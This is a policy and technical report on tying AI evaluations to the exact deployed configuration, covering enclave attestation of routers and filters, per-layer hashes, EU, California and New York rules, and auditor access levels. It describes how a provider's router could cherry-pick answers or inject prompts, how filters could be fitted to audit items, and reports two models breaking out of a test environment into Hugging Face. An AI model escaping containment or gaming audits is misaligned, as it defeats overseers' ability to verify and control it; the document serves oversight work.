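If the May group saved the signed statements, it could find the cause by counting how many answers came from each model. But the count would apply only to its own requests, since the router might handle other customers' requests differently. The group also couldn't tell from the signatures what rule the router followed.

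The router can affect the results in other ways. It could send A the same question five times and choose which answer to return, and that answer would still have a genuine signature. It could also add instructions to the prompt. A customer could detect this by comparing the hash of their own prompt with the one in the signed statement, but if the provider always adds a system prompt before the text reaches the enclave, the hashes never match, so a mismatch would not reveal any further instructions. Finally, the router could block a request and write the refusal itself, without a signature. An auditor should treat an unsigned refusal as coming from an unknown system.

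The provider can solve this by putting the router inside the measured boundary. The router would run in its own enclave, check the attestations of A and B, and hold the only keys that let requests reach them. It would then sign each final answer together with the hashes of its own code, the system prompt, the filters and the model that answered. Customers would encrypt their requests for the router's enclave, so nothing could alter them on the way.

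Even this is not enough if the routing rule depends on outside information. Suppose the rule sends requests to B whenever A is busy. The enclave proves that the router followed the rule, but the operator supplies A's load figures and could report that A is always busy. An evaluation of M would then have to give separate results for A and B, or the signed record would have to include the share of requests that went to each.

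*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system meant to prove more of the configuration, including which hidden prompt, numerical precision and reasoning budget the provider used, without revealing the prompt. It is also meant to work with ordinary serving software instead of a special integer model. The system is still at an early stage. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, and the argument that the proofs keep the provider's secrets is incomplete.

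### Changing a filter without starting again

Ristea and Mavroudis count it as a strength of attestation that any change to the configuration produces a different report, but this creates a problem when the boundary is wider. If a provider updates its misuse filter every day and attests the whole configuration with a single hash, M has a new identity every day. A week-long evaluation would be out of date before it was finished, even if the filter had no effect on what the evaluation measured.

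The provider can avoid this by attesting the layers separately, in signed statements that each list a separate hash for the weights, system prompt, filter, router and serving software. The evaluator would state which layers each claim depends on, and the claim would stay tied to the hashes of those layers if any other layer changed.

Which layers a result must be bound to depends on the exact wording of the claim. For example, Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA's science questions without a filter depends on the weights, the prompt and the serving set-up. How often a customer gets a correct answer also depends on the filter, which blocked more than a third of the questions. Replacing the filter would therefore break the binding for the customer result but not for the unfiltered one.

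M's refusal rate depends on the filter, but a new filter doesn't always require a full retest. Suppose that in March the model itself refused 75 of the 100 requests, and the filter blocked the answers to 15 of the other 25, for a total of 90 refusals. In May, only the filter's hash has changed. The provider can run the new filter on the 25 saved requests and answers without rerunning the model. If the filter blocks three of them, the new total is 78. This works only if the March group or the provider saved the model's unfiltered answers.

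Schnabl and colleagues' protocol could automate this check, because it already links attestations in a chain. One attestation connects the original model to the quantized copy, another connects the copy to its audit score, and a third connects both to a customer's answer. A provider could add an attestation for each day's filter. An enclave would run the new filter on the auditor's secret set of saved answers and publish the score with the filter's hash before the filter went into service. The provider wouldn't see the test items, but it could use the daily scores to gradually fit the filter to them, so the auditor would need to replace some items regularly.

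Separate attestation works best when the layers act independently, but they often don't. Part of Fable 5's cyber safeguard reads the model's internal activations, so nobody can test a new version of that part on saved text alone. If a blocked request goes to a fallback model, a new filter also changes how often that model answers. A security fix to the enclave changes the hash of the serving software, and someone has to confirm that the answers stay the same. A change to the system prompt is the hardest case, because the model reads the prompt with every request. The auditor could tell from separate hashes that only the prompt had changed, but would still have to run M again to learn whether it refuses as often as before.

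## What can regulators require, and when must an evaluation be repeated?

Most of these proofs need the provider's cooperation, which a regulator can sometimes compel. How much that helps depends on what each law regulates. An evaluation describes one configuration, but the laws that apply to advanced AI regulate models, systems or services. A provider can often change the configuration without creating a new model, system or service.

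### Models and systems in EU law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from a system. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. A system is what people use, and it combines a model with an interface and other components. In the running example, the model is M's weights, and the system is those weights together with the system prompt, filter and router.

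Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The documentation covers the architecture, release date, training process and evaluation results. Companies that build on the model get a shorter version, and the public gets only a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, must also evaluate the models, test them adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

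In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. M in March and M in May would therefore usually be legally the same model, even if the provider had fine-tuned it in between. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. GPT-4o, one of these models, is due to leave the API before then.

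The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, is more specific about versions. Its documentation form includes a unique model name, the names of the public versions covered, and evidence of the model's authenticity where available. That evidence can be a hash for a downloadable model, but the form's example for a hosted model is the endpoint's address, which doesn't identify the system that handles requests sent there.

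Signatories with systemic-risk models also send the AI Office a Model Report, of which outsiders see at most a summary. The report describes the versions on the market and how their safeguards and risks differ, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably appear as two versions. Each updated report has a changelog, a date and a version number, but the number identifies the revision of the report rather than the model.

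The Act has firmer identification rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The documentation must give the system's version and explain how it relates to earlier versions, and a public EU database will list most of these systems under a traceable reference. Looking up the reference wouldn't let an outsider check that the running system matched it. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates for these rules to take effect as December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

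The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the delay. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the law also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. For a product such as ChatGPT, one regulator now oversees the model's weights as well as the prompts and filters around them.

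### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risk. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

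The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission's decision on an evaluation to specify the technical means, the components and the time limit, and allows it to set a minimum connection speed. Access can extend beyond an API to the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during a conversation. It can include everything the provider's own employees can access. The rules have applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

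If M's fall from 90 refusals to 78 raised a compliance question, the Commission could proceed as follows:

1. Request the system prompts, filter versions, routing rules and deployment records for March to May. The provider would risk a fine if it gave incorrect or misleading answers.
2. If the answers left a gap, order access to the weights, the filter and the machines that serve M.
3. Hash the files on those machines and compare them with any hash published or deposited in March.
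4. Send the March group's probes to the endpoint opened for the evaluation and, from an ordinary account, to the public endpoint.

The fourth step is necessary because a provider could give the regulator a different configuration from the one its customers get, perhaps by accident. The regulation forbids technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, but it doesn't require the provider to prove that the regulator's endpoint matches the customers' endpoint.

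The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's access, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the private probes and tune M to them. But those logs could also have shown which filter and machines handled each request, so the Commission would have to collect that information another way during the test.

None of these powers can restore a configuration that no longer exists, and the regulation doesn't require providers to keep each version in working order. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. A dispute about M's filter in March 2026 could therefore still be open in 2031 or later. Signatories to the Code keep their documentation for ten years, which would help to establish what M was but wouldn't allow anyone to test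 it with new questions.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission doesn't seem to have used its stronger power by announcing an evaluation under Article 92 by early December. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, so the unit can hardly follow every change to every hosted model.

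The AI Office therefore needs others to tell it when something has changed. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. An employee who knows about an unannounced change could use the whistleblower channel.

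### The Grok investigation

The Commission's Grok case tests how much a regulator can learn that outsiders can't. It falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. They must do this every year and before they launch a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

The European Commission opened a case on the social network X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026. The case concerns whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service in the EU, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, traces those duties to Articles 34 and 35 of the Act. The Commission will also examine whether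 X submitted a special risk report before it launched the functions, as ICTbusiness' *EC Launches Probe Into X Over Grok Issues* reports.

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that, because Grok's versions were unclear, the audit trail for regulatory compliance was "effectively broken". That is a fair description for outsiders, who could save an image and note the time but couldn't see which weights, instructions or filters had produced it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, also finds that users can get Grok in three variants. If a tester found in February that Grok refused to undress a person in a photograph, the cause could have been a retrained model, a new filter or a restriction on that variant or account.

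The Commission could demand much more. Under the DSA it can require information from X and from other companies that may know about a suspected infringement, inspect premises, and ask for explanations of algorithms. On 8 January, before it opened the case, it ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. If xAI, Grok's developer, kept good deployment records, investigators could use the time of each image to identify the version and filter in use. The Commission has not published any such records, so outsiders can't tell whether they exist.

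The main legal question, whether X had to assess Grok in its annual risk reports, also doesn't depend on the version. Vergnolle reports that none of X's three reports mentioned or assessed Grok. If X had to include it, the omission was a failure whichever version was running. Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is part of X's service or a related system, though X could argue that it is a separate service. One of the reports covered child sexual abuse material in general and rated its spread on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle cites an estimate that Grok users later generated at least 23,000 such images.

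Ristea and Mavroudis's claim is therefore too strong as a statement about the regulator, at least on the public evidence. Version records matter more for judging whether X's remedy worked. The case was still open when Vergnolle's article was published on 3 December.

xAI's position under the AI Act adds a further difficulty. When the Code of Practice opened for signature in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It therefore did not commit itself to the form that lists a model's public versions, though the Act's own documentation duty applies to it.

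The scandal also influenced the law. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in June, cites the widespread use of AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material as the reason for a new ban. The ban took effect on 2 December and applies to systems, so a regulator who enforces it will have to examine the filters as well as the weights.

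### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, and the intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

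SB 53 requires a transparency report for substantially modified models, but its duty to justify changes applies only to changes in the general safety framework that large developers must publish. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore overstate the law when they summarise it as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could treat the same change differently and both comply.

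SB 53 doesn't require the report to include a hash, a snapshot name or a filter version. A developer may redact trade secrets if it keeps the full text for five years. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no agency a power like the Commission's to order access to a model and test it.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, but it would not have required them to preserve the system they tested. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced most of the bill's text with duties modelled on California's SB 53, including the report on new or substantially modified models. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually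 gives them 15 days.

### Which changes require a new assessment?

| Rules | What they regulate | What calls for a new assessment or report | Identifier that outsiders can check on a hosted system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code, systemic-risk models | Model, with its versions described | A material change in capability, behaviour, use or risk; six months for the most capable models | None |
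| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | System | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | A registered reference, with no proof that the running system matches it |
| DSA | Platform service | One year, or a new function with a critical impact on risk | None |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Frontier model | A new or substantially modified model | None |

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer can count operations and a regulator can check the count, but it mostly measures how much a model cost to make. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with $3\times10^{25}$ operations, that threshold is $10^{25}$, and fine-tuning the model to stop refusing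 harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that. Compute thresholds are therefore a poor way to decide when to repeat a test, though they are a reasonable way to decide which companies a law covers.

A change in capability or risk is a better reason to retest, but a provider may not know that either has changed until it retests. The Code partly addresses this by calling for lighter, often automated, evaluations at set points during a model's life. The provider must do a full update when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. If the cause is a deliberate change, the provider must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The Commission can also reopen a closed case after a significant change in a model's systemic risks.

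Suppose the Code and SB 53 both cover M, and M's provider makes three changes. The provider adds a line to the system prompt telling M to assume that security questions come from professionals. It compresses M by rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4. It retunes the misuse filter to block fewer harmless requests.

| Change | Training compute | Changed capability or risk | Changed safeguards | Elapsed time |
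|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | No | Yes, if M helps with materially more dangerous requests | Yes, if the old prompt was part of the safety case | At the next scheduled report |
| Compressed model | No | Probably not for dangerous abilities, but M may refuse different requests | Possibly, if a safeguard reads M's internal activations | At the next scheduled report |
| Retuned filter | No | Yes, if materially more dangerous answers get through | Yes | At the next scheduled report |

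Under SB 53, the compressed model is the likeliest of the three to count as a modified version, because it is the only one with different weights. Yet the other two could do more to M's refusal rate. M could fall from 90 refusals to 78 through a new filter without the provider owing anyone a new transparency report. (If its published framework promised a particular filter, a looser one could still breach SB 53, because large developers have to follow their own frameworks.)

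The Code covers all three changes in principle, but the provider decides whether each is material. A provider can misjudge this in good faith, as Anthropic did with its word limit for Claude Code.

A time limit is useful because it requires a review even if nobody has noticed a change. If changes happen at random times between six-monthly reports, the average delay before review is three months. But the Code waives the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and permitted uses haven't changed. A provider that thought its new filter made no difference could therefore skip both the immediate update and the scheduled one.

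Evaluators can avoid some of this uncertainty by stating in the original report what would trigger a retest. Staufer and colleagues recommend saying whether an evaluation will be repeated, and when or under what conditions. They give substantial fine-tuning, new system components and a new deployment context as examples of changes that could make a result obsolete. For M's refusal rate, a sensible rule would be to repeat all 100 requests after any change to the weights or system prompt, and to run the saved answers through any new filter. The evaluator could also send the baseline probes every month in case the provider missed a change or didn't announce it. If a retest is meant to show that the old result still holds, the evaluator should set the margin for an equivalence test beforehand.

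### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor can apply such triggers only if someone lets them see the changes. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from researchers at more than 20 organisations, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. None of the laws above includes these levels.

| Level | Typical access | Length and rough cost | How auditors link the audited system to the deployed one |
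|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal information | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Mostly the company's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, sample logs, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | A comparison of the two models' statistical signatures |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process | Several years; several million dollars a year | Continuous monitoring, with certificates that lapse after material changes |
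| AAL-4, very high | Weights, training data and deployment settings, plus unannounced inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

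For M, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor could switch off the filter and learn how many of the 90 refusals came from the model itself. This would help explain a later drop, but the auditor would still rely on the company's assurance that the public gets the same model and filter. An AAL-2 auditor checks this. Like other comparisons of outputs, the check can easily miss a routing rule that affects few requests. AAL-2 auditors also assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

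Even an accurate audit of M might reveal little about the company's other systems. A developer may run previews for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit of the best-behaved system can mislead people about the rest, so it recommends auditing the company as a whole.

Providers have good reasons to worry about giving auditors deeper access. Thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and every extra person or machine with access to the weights creates another opportunity for theft. An auditor who works for several competitors could carry ideas from one to another. Export controls may also prevent foreign nationals from seeing some material.

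A company considering buying another can limit these risks by using a "clean team", which studies the confidential records but stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could work on the AI company's premises or on monitored devices, each see only part of the system, and sign contracts that make them liable for leaks. A secure test environment can also protect the auditor by hiding the test questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one that uses secure enclaves, but only on small systems that were not in production.

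The European Commission's rules take a similar approach. Before it appoints an outside expert, the Commission must consider the expert's security arrangements and any contracts with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. It must also protect business secrets, and usually shows unredacted files only to named outside lawyers and experts. Because a confidentiality duty doesn't stop hackers, these rules address concerns about trade secrets better than concerns about theft.

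The security concern justifies strict control over where and how auditors see the weights, but it is a weak reason to refuse every check. To find out whether M's filter changed between March and May, an auditor needs two hashes and a deployment log, none of which would let a thief copy the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If M's provider wouldn't supply even the hashes, the auditor could reasonably decline to extend the March certificate to the system running in May.
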